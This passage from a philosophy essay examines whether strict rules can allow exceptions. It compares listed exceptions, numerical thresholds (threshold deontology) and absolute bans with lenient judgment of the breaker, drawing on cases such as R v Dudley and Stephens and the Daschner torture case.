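The method works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose one school in 10,000 suffers a deadly attack each year without a strict rule, and the rule halves this risk. A researcher who followed 1,000 schools with the rule and 1,000 without it for ten years would expect an average of 0.5 attacks with the rule and 1 without it. Chance could easily hide the difference or reverse it. Districts may also adopt strict rules because they already have more violence, which would make the rules look harmful even if they worked.

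The victims of a rigid rule can also be hard to identify. A woman who dies waiting for a liver dies of liver disease, and her family can't name the willing donor whose organs deteriorated because he took too long to die. Nobody knows whether the German ruling will one day lead to a thousand deaths on the ground, or whether the old law would have led a minister to shoot down an airliner that only had a broken radio. Lie-Panis and colleagues could calculate the loss from rigidity in their model only because they had specified everyone's patience and hardships themselves.

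People sometimes learn what a rule was worth when somebody breaks it, as when Americans left the donor registry in 2025. One country could test the dead donor rule more directly by letting dying patients donate before death and seeing whether fewer people registered as donors. But if trust collapsed, reinstating the rule might not restore it, and people on the waiting list would be harmed.

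## Can a rule allow exceptions and stay strong?

People who object to a rigid rule usually want to add an exception rather than to abolish it, and they hope the rule will keep working as before in every other case. Truog and Miller would let surgeons take organs only from certain patients, and the German politicians wanted to allow shooting down only hijacked planes. An army that bans the killing of prisoners could allow for extreme cases in at least three ways.

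| | What the army orders | Killing a prisoner to save ten soldiers | Killing a prisoner to save 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **List the exceptions** | "Do not kill prisoners, except one who is attacking you" | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless somebody thought to list it |
| **Set a threshold** | "Do not kill prisoners unless this prevents at least 1,000 deaths" | Forbidden | Allowed |
| **Keep the ban and judge the breaker** | "Do not kill prisoners" | Forbidden, with a severe sentence | Forbidden, with a light sentence or a pardon |

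The designs differ in how well other people can predict what a soldier will do, how easily he can abuse the rule, and what happens when obeying it would be a disaster.

### Is an exception part of the rule?

In *Exceptions* (1991), Schauer argued that whether something counts as an exception or as part of the rule depends on how the rule is worded. A club that admits "bachelors" has the same policy as one that admits "men, except married men". The second version needs an exception only because "men" is a broader word than "bachelors". The same is true of "do not murder" and "do not kill, except in self-defence, in war or to carry out a lawful sentence". If Schauer is right, a clearly worded exception makes a rule narrower but no less strict. For example, a sign reading "No vehicles except ambulances" bans motorcycles as strictly as one reading "No vehicles".

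A clear exception can even strengthen the rest of the rule. Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, traces that saying to a speech by Cicero. A prosecutor had challenged the Roman citizenship of Balbus, who came from what is now Cádiz. Cicero pointed out that some of Rome's treaties forbade it to make citizens of particular peoples. Nobody would have bothered to write this if Rome couldn't normally do so, and the treaty with Balbus's city had no such clause. By the same reasoning, a rule against killing that excuses self-defence implies that it doesn't excuse revenge. (The inference isn't always safe. As an English judge observed in 1792, lawmakers sometimes add an exception out of anxiety, for a case the law would never have covered.)

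*The Real Rules Have No Exceptions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further than Schauer. Suppose you have a rule against eating cookies, but you eat some at a bakery that makes the best in the state, because this seems like a legitimate exception. The essay argues that your real rule is the one you stated plus whatever makes an exception seem legitimate to you. It may be something like "no cookies, unless this is a rare chance to try something special". Once you put the full rule into words, you can predict your own behaviour better and decide whether you approve of the rule or would rather give up the exception.

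A reader replied that the list would never end. You would presumably eat a cookie if someone held a gun to your head, or if a doctor prescribed it. The essay's author answers that a cookie prescribed by a doctor serves the rule's purpose, which is to protect your health. The gun doesn't need a clause of its own either, since one general principle can cover it, as in Jewish law, where danger to life suspends most other rules. (Murder is one of the rules it doesn't suspend.)

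This is sensible for a diet, but it requires people to consult the rule's purpose. A rule that many people apply has fixed wording partly so that they don't have to agree on its purpose.

Some good exceptions are also very hard to put into words. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how a girl of five or six came up to his team on an Afghan hillside with some goats and a radio, and reported their position to fighters. By Scharre's account, the laws of war would have let the soldiers shoot her, since she was acting as a scout. None of them suggested it. Nor did anyone propose a new rule for such cases, and it isn't obvious what that rule should cover. The essay accepts that some judgments are hard to spell out, but argues that people should at least admit openly that their judgment may override the rule. That would be honest, but outsiders can't rely much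 on a rule that people will set aside whenever they think it best.

A list of exceptions is therefore predictable if its terms are clear, and someone who wants to abuse it has to fit his case into one of them. But it can't cover a disaster that nobody foresaw. Delaware's legislators wrote an exception after a school expelled a girl over a cake knife, but it didn't help the next child because he faced suspension rather than expulsion. Legislators could keep adding exceptions after each bad result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers find moral rules with such exceptions implausible because the exceptions look ad hoc. Defenders answer that we need finely divided rules anyway, since some wrongs deserve more punishment than others.

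### Exceptions that nobody can list

Hart held that a rule ending in "unless" is still a rule, even though he thought nobody could list everything that might follow the word. For example, you may have to break a promise to visit a friend because someone else is dangerously ill, but that doesn't show that you had no rule about keeping promises.

Holton asks how such a rule could settle anything. If a complete list has to follow the word "unless", nobody can write the rule. If the clause is merely "unless there is a good reason not to", the rule is trivial. He suggests adding a premise, which he calls "That's it", to the argument that applies the rule:

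1. This is a killing.
2. If something is a killing, and That's it, then it is wrong.
3. That's it: no other true fact and moral rule would overturn the verdict.
4. This is therefore wrong.

Suppose the killer was defending himself. The third premise, "That's it", is then false, because a further fact changes the verdict. We need a longer argument: this was a killing in self-defence, killing in self-defence isn't wrong, and that's it. If he could have saved himself by closing a door, we need a still longer one. We can always imagine another fact that would overturn the verdict, but the verdict changes only if that fact is true. If nobody attacked the killer and nothing else excuses him, the killing was wrong, even though no one can list everything that might have excused it.

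This shows that open-ended exceptions are logically compatible with a binding rule. Holton accepts that it doesn't provide a procedure for deciding cases, since nobody can check an endless list. He thinks legal rules mainly help judges test their first reactions and justify their decisions to others.

If every rule ends in "unless", a judge could apparently escape any of them by finding a new exception. Holton answers that judges also have attitudes about which exceptions are legitimate. In 1898 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that its own past decisions bound it. The ruling could only have worked on judges who already respected past decisions, but it strengthened that habit, much as a resolution strengthens a smoker's intention to quit. In 1966 the Lords announced that they would depart from past decisions when it seemed right. Holton thinks such resolutions make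 it harder, but not impossible, to reconsider a question. He also wonders whether stating an escape clause openly makes a rule feel less binding, just as a resolution is easier to break if you dwell on being able to change it.

How well an open exception works therefore depends heavily on who applies it. Judges have similar training, publish their reasons and know that a higher court may overrule them. A patrol leader behind enemy lines has none of these checks, and a rule with an "unless …" clause would leave him to make a judgment that the army didn't trust him to make.

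Väyrynen's *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* offers a test for when an exception is legitimate. We ask why a kind of act is normally wrong, and allow an exception if that reason is missing. For example, if lying is wrong because it damages the useful practice of trusting one another, it may not be wrong to lie in the board game Diplomacy, where everybody expects it. If lying is wrong because people are entitled to the truth, it may not be wrong to lie to a death squad, which has no right to know where its victims are.

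The test gives different results for people who accept the same rule for different reasons, which makes it less useful among strangers. Väyrynen mentions several explanations of why killing is wrong, including that it deprives the victim of a valuable future and that it shows ill will. A surgeon who reluctantly killed one patient to save five might count as an exception if ill will were the whole explanation, but not if the loss of a future were. The test also covers only exceptions where the usual reason is absent. A prisoner whose death would save ten soldiers still has a future to lose, so anyone who wants to justify killing him has to argue that something outweighs that loss.

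Moral particularists doubt that morality needs rules at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains their central claim that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. That something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but for someone protesting an unjust law it may be a reason to do it. Ross's duties are open to this objection too, because each one always counts in the same direction. Particularists think a good moral judge needs principles only as an aid, and learns the different ways in which cruelty or dishonesty can matter much as a fluent speaker learns the uses of the word "and".

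Holton is sympathetic but thinks strong versions go too far. People have found exceptions to a great many moral rules, but this doesn't prove that every rule has one. Those who accept Anscombe's ban on punishing a man known to be innocent will say that no one has yet found an exception to it.

A society may still need rules even if particularists are right about what makes acts wrong. Hooker imagined a particularist who asks you to help with her harvest now in return for a promise to help with yours next month. If all you know about her is that she gives promises whatever weight they seem to deserve at the time, you may well decline. A particularist could accept this and support firm rules for harvests, prisoners and traffic, as tools that people need because they can't know one another's thoughts.

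### How many lives should it take?

A threshold deals with disasters that nobody foresaw, because it refers to their size instead of their kind. In its simplest form, a person may kill one innocent person only if

*N* ≥ *T*,

where *N* is the number of deaths this prevents and *T* is the threshold. Absolutists in effect set *T* at infinity, and simple consequentialists set it at two. Nagel once mentioned fifty as a possible figure. Philosophers call the view threshold deontology, or moderate deontology.

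In the simplest version the threshold stays the same whatever the wrong. In the sliding-scale version, it rises with the seriousness of what one does, so that

*N* ≥ *T*(*w*),

where *w* measures the wrong. As a toy example, *T* might be 1 for telling a lie, 50 for killing one person and 100 for killing two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may always give the same answers as a form of consequentialism in which people count the wrongs they commit more heavily than other bad results. A threshold of 50 is what we get if a killing counts as much as 50 deaths.

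Hooker's rule-consequentialism allows exceptions without using numbers. Its ideal code includes a rule that people must prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules to do so. Someone following the code would keep a promise when breaking it would do only slightly more good, but would break it to save a town. This "disaster clause" answers the complaint that rule-consequentialists would allow a disaster rather than break a good rule. It probably does little damage to trust, since hardly anyone who accepts a promise expects the other person to keep it if that would mean a catastrophe.

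The difficulty is deciding how many deaths count as a "disaster". If ten are enough, the patrol leader may kill his prisoner, and the clause permits much of what the rule forbids. With a threshold in the thousands, the clause hardly ever applies, and people may still have to let hundreds die. Hooker can leave the threshold to common sense, but strict rules are supposed to guard against frightened people's judgment.

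Alexander raised the main objection to thresholds, which Hurd (2018) summarizes in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*. The objection is that deontologists seem to add thresholds only to escape embarrassing examples, and that nothing else in their theory justifies a threshold or determines where it should go.

Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, develops the second point. Suppose that terrorists will blow up a plane with 400 people on board unless you murder someone. If the murder would be wrong to save one person and right to save 400, the answer must change at some number in between. But nobody can explain why that number should be 57 rather than 56.

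A common reply is that many useful words have no sharp boundary. Red shades into orange, yet we can still tell a tomato from a carrot. Ellis answers that people agree roughly where red changes to orange. With murder, a boundary "somewhere between 50 and 60" is as arbitrary as "57", and so is one "somewhere between 7 and 20". He thinks this is because, if murder is wrong in itself, whatever its results, deontologists have no common scale on which to weigh it against the results of refusing to commit it.

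He contrasts this with a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a heart-attack patient to hospital. Speed limits exist to prevent death and injury, so we can compare the risk the driver creates with the risk to the patient. Ellis suggests modelling moral requirements on laws like this. The law's aim would indicate a reasonable range for the threshold, and lawmakers could pick a number within it, as they do for the driving age. That would suit an army or a rule-consequentialist, but a deontologist would have to give up the idea that killing is wrong apart from any such aim.

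In *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, Cook (2017) thinks that deontologists can keep this idea without being arbitrary if they replace the single threshold with a range. For instance, you must not kill to save fewer than 50 lives, may kill or not to save between 50 and 100, and must kill to save more than 100. The community's considered judgments determine the range, which begins where people, on average, become unsure and ends where they stop being unsure. Cook argues that this isn't arbitrary because the theory is only meant to describe common-sense morality.

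Ellis had already objected that people must be able to ask whether their own community is right. Cook replies that the judgments can change as people discuss and reflect. But on this view, a reformer who thinks the threshold should be 500 would be wrong until she had persuaded enough people. Cook also sets aside the judgments of absolutists and thoroughgoing consequentialists as contrary to common sense, which makes agreement easier to reach but excludes the people who disagree most. The survey would also be hard to conduct, because people's answers about numbers depend a good deal on whether they see one case or several.

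Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, tries to show that thresholds belong in deontology. In the paper's example, Janik can stop a bomb from killing 10,001 people, but only by retrieving a detonator from inside an innocent bystander, who will die. Deontologists usually say that respect forbids him to kill the bystander. Johnson argues that Janik also owes respect to the 10,001 and must give them a real part in his decision, which he fails to do if no number of people could ever change his mind.

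Johnson also argues that the constraint still applies to Janik when he rightly overrides it. A rich woman who saves 10,000 lives with a donation can be delighted with herself, but we would worry about Janik if he felt the same way. He should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls "tragic remorse", a kind of guilt people can feel even when they know they did the right thing. He may also owe some form of reparation.

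This explains better than most accounts why a permitted killing is still terrible. The argument for having a threshold is weaker. An absolutist can say that the 10,001 do affect Janik's choices, because he must do everything else he can to save them, even at great personal sacrifice. Johnson also gives reasons for setting the threshold well above five, but they don't settle whether it should be 50 or 5,000.

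### The hundredth hostage

In his other objections, Alexander grants that we have found the right number. He discusses several cases in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), and Cook quotes three of them and tries to answer them. In each, a terrorist has hidden his hostages near bombs, and the police may torture an innocent person only if doing so would save at least 100 lives.

In the first case, a terrorist holds 100 hostages, and the police torture his innocent mother until he reveals where one of them is. Only 99 are now in danger, which is below the threshold, so the police apparently have to stop. They have tortured a woman to save one person, which the threshold was supposed to forbid, and the other 99 hostages only helped the total reach the threshold.

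Cook replies that the police shouldn't stop, because the whole process will save 100 people and that justifies the torture from start to finish. He accepts that if the terrorist stopped talking after fifty people had been saved, the torture would never have been permissible. But the police can't know when they begin whether he will stop early, so they can't use the rule to decide whether to begin. It might be better to count the lives they can reasonably expect to save, although this would bring back the problems about risk.

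In the second case there are only 99 hostages, so the police may not torture anyone. They trick a man in a wheelchair into moving close to the bomb. His move raises the number of lives at stake to 100, so the police may now torture the mother, and everyone is saved. The man may even be better off, since the explosion might have injured him where he was before.

Cook argues that the police may not lure the man, because they would be breaking one constraint to get permission to break another. This seems right, but it only rules out luring. If a postman walked into the danger area by chance, his arrival would still save the other 99, so they should hope that somebody comes along. Most legal thresholds have odd effects of this kind. A thief in California, for example, may wish that a coat had cost $949, just under the felony threshold. We accept this in law because the law has to draw a line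 somewhere, but it is harder to accept if the line is supposed to separate an atrocity from a duty.

In the third case, the police torture both the terrorist's brother and his sister because they don't know whether torturing one would be enough. If 100 lives can justify torturing one person but not two, it is unclear which of the two they wronged. A sliding scale helps a little, because it would require perhaps 200 lives to justify torturing two people. The police then know that they may not torture both, but if they do, it is still unclear whose rights they violated.

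The sliding scale also prevents an abuse that a fixed threshold allows. Some American researchers estimated that each execution prevents 18 murders, a figure that others strongly disputed. With a fixed threshold of 50 lives saved, a government could not justify executing one innocent person. But it could justify executing 100 innocent people, because that would save 1,800. If the threshold rises by 50 with each person killed, the 100 executions would have to save 5,000 people, so the government could not justify them either. *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* argues on other grounds that people can accept thresholds without having to support the death penalty, even if executions deter murder.

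Michael Levin, a philosopher who defended torture in a 1982 magazine article, thought that a threshold couldn't hold. He argued that once you admit you would torture a terrorist to save millions, you have accepted that the question is one of balancing lives, and you must then consider torture to save 300 people on a jumbo jet, or ten. This doesn't strictly follow, since a threshold of 1,000 forbids torture to save ten as firmly as an absolute ban does. But the argument is effective in practice, because a defender of the threshold can't say why 1,000 is enough and 900 isn't.

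A threshold is therefore much better than a list at preventing enormous disasters, but worse at resisting pressure. It also gives anyone who wants to kill a reason to exaggerate how many people would otherwise die. And although a court can apply a numerical threshold, people who must enforce a norm together may be unable to keep to one.

### Keeping the ban and judging the breaker

Some of these problems disappear if the rule stays absolute and leniency comes later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a moral version of this idea, in which someone who tortures an innocent person to save a thousand acts wrongly but deserves praise. It objects that this gives people no guidance, because they won't know whether to avoid the wrong or seek the praise. The idea is less odd in law, where a legislature writes a ban to guide everyone beforehand and a judge later sentences one person,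 knowing much more about the case.

In 1884 the yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic, and its crew of four escaped in a dinghy with two tins of turnips. After nearly three weeks the captain, Tom Dudley, with the agreement of another crewman, Edwin Stephens, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was seventeen and very ill. The three survivors ate the body until a ship picked them up four days later. Dudley told officials openly what he had done. Sailors generally accepted that castaways might have to eat one of their own, though by custom they were supposed to draw lots first.

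In *R v Dudley and Stephens*, Lord Coleridge, the chief justice, held that necessity was no defence to murder. He asked who was to judge such a necessity, and how anyone could compare the value of lives. He admitted that the temptation had been terrible, and wrote, "We are often compelled to set up standards we cannot reach ourselves". The judges sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death. But Coleridge pointed out that the Crown could show mercy, and the Crown commuted the sentence to six months in prison.

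This combination kept a frightening precedent out of the law without hanging two men for something most people pitied. It probably weakened deterrence very little, since starving men who expect to die within days have no reason to fear the gallows. That was partly luck, because shipwrecked sailors can't plan a killing around the leniency shown in an earlier case. Medieval defendants who had killed in self-defence could expect a pardon, but they at least had to wait for it in prison.

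Police officers are in a different position, because every week they meet suspects who won't talk. In September 2002 the law student Magnus Gäfgen kidnapped eleven-year-old Jakob von Metzler in Frankfurt and collected a ransom. After his arrest he wouldn't say where Jakob was. Wolfgang Daschner, the city's deputy police chief, ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain, and recorded the order in the file. Gäfgen soon told the police where to find Jakob, whom he had killed before collecting the ransom.

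In 2004 a German court rejected Daschner and the officer's claim of necessity and convicted them, but gave them only a caution and suspended fines of €10,800 and €3,600. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that the threat was inhuman treatment, which no emergency can justify. It also criticised the sentences as almost token and too light to deter other officers, and was troubled that Daschner had later become head of a police department. On this view, a state can break an absolute ban by punishing the breach too lightly.

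The legal scholar Oren Gross has defended a version of this design, which he calls "official disobedience". The law would forbid torture absolutely, but an official facing a real catastrophe might decide to break it, admit this publicly and accept the consequences. The public would then judge the act. Prosecutors could drop the case, a jury could acquit or the government could issue a pardon, but if the public disapproved, the official would go to prison. Gross prefers this to the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's proposal that judges issue torture warrants in advance, which would make torture lawful. He hopes that uncertainty about the verdict will stop officials from acting unless they are convinced they have no choice.

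This requires officials to be honest and the public to be fair. Daschner met the first condition by recording his order, but officials who break the law don't usually record it. The public may also judge poorly soon after an attack, especially when the person mistreated is a suspected terrorist or a child's murderer. In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court banned certain harsh interrogation methods but said an interrogator might still plead necessity at trial. According to the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, more than a thousand complaints over the next two decades led to no indictments of interrogators. An official who knew that record would have had little reason to fear a trial.

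### When does a penalty become a price?

If officials can predict leniency, they may weigh the likely penalty against their reasons for breaking the ban. Suppose the sentence for torture is ten years, but nine out of ten officials who claim an emergency receive a pardon. The expected penalty is then one year, and officials will break the ban for reasons that seem to them worth a year in prison.

A penalty can even weaken a rule that people used to follow without one. In an experiment published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had several Israeli day-care centres introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents apparently began to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the teachers. A murder conviction is much harder to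 see as a fee than a fine of a few dollars is, which is a reason to convict people like Dudley even when nobody wants to punish them severely.

The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen pointed out in 1984 that leniency would do less harm if ordinary people heard only the strict rule, while judges also knew about the excuses. He called this "acoustic separation". But it can't last where newspapers report the sentences, and people who expect to need an excuse are the most likely to study those reports.

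A rule can also allow exceptions but attach a carefully chosen penalty to them. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann published a model of central banks that works this way. A government can boost employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expect. Once people learn to expect this, inflation rises without any gain in employment. One remedy is to hand the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but such a banker will do too little in a severe recession. Lohmann's model therefore lets the government override the banker, but only if it accepts a fixed penalty, *c*.

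A simplified example shows how the choice of *c* matters. Suppose that in 90 years out of 100, overriding the banker gains the government 2 points of popularity but harms the country by 1 point, because everyone saw it coming. In the other 10 years, a crisis occurs and overriding gains the government and the country 20 points each. The government overrides whenever it gains more than *c*, and each time it does, the country also loses *c*.

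| Cost *c* | When the government overrides | Result for the country over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every year | 10 × 20 − 90 × 1 − 100 × 1 = 10 |
| 3 | Only in crises | 10 × 20 − 10 × 3 = 170 |
| 15 | Only in crises | 10 × 20 − 10 × 15 = 50 |
| 25 | Never | 0 |

The best penalty is just above 2, which is enough to outweigh the everyday temptation. With a higher penalty, the country loses more in each crisis without preventing any more abuse, and above 20 the government can't act even in a crisis. Lohmann likewise found that the best penalty is above zero but finite. In the full model the government never incurs it, because the banker sees an override coming in a crisis and gives way just enough to prevent it.

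For the Frankfurt police, this suggests a penalty large enough that no officer would threaten a suspect just to close a case, but small enough that someone would still do it to save a city. One problem is that the officer would serve the sentence while other people benefited, so the same penalty could be too high for one officer and too low for another. A selfish officer might let a thousand strangers die to avoid a year in prison, and a fanatic might gladly serve ten.

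A fixed cost also responds only to what people believe is at stake. Daschner thought he might save a living child, and he would probably have gone ahead if the fine had been ten times as large. Suppose the government in the example mistakes 30 of the ordinary years for crises, and each of these mistakes costs the country 10 points instead of 1. With *c* at 3 it now overrides 40 times, and the result is

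10 × 20 − 30 × 10 − 40 × 3 = −220.

Raising *c* to 15 makes this worse, because the government still believes it stands to gain 20, so it keeps overriding the banker and incurs the higher *c* every time. The country now does best if *c* is above 20, because then the government never overrides the banker.
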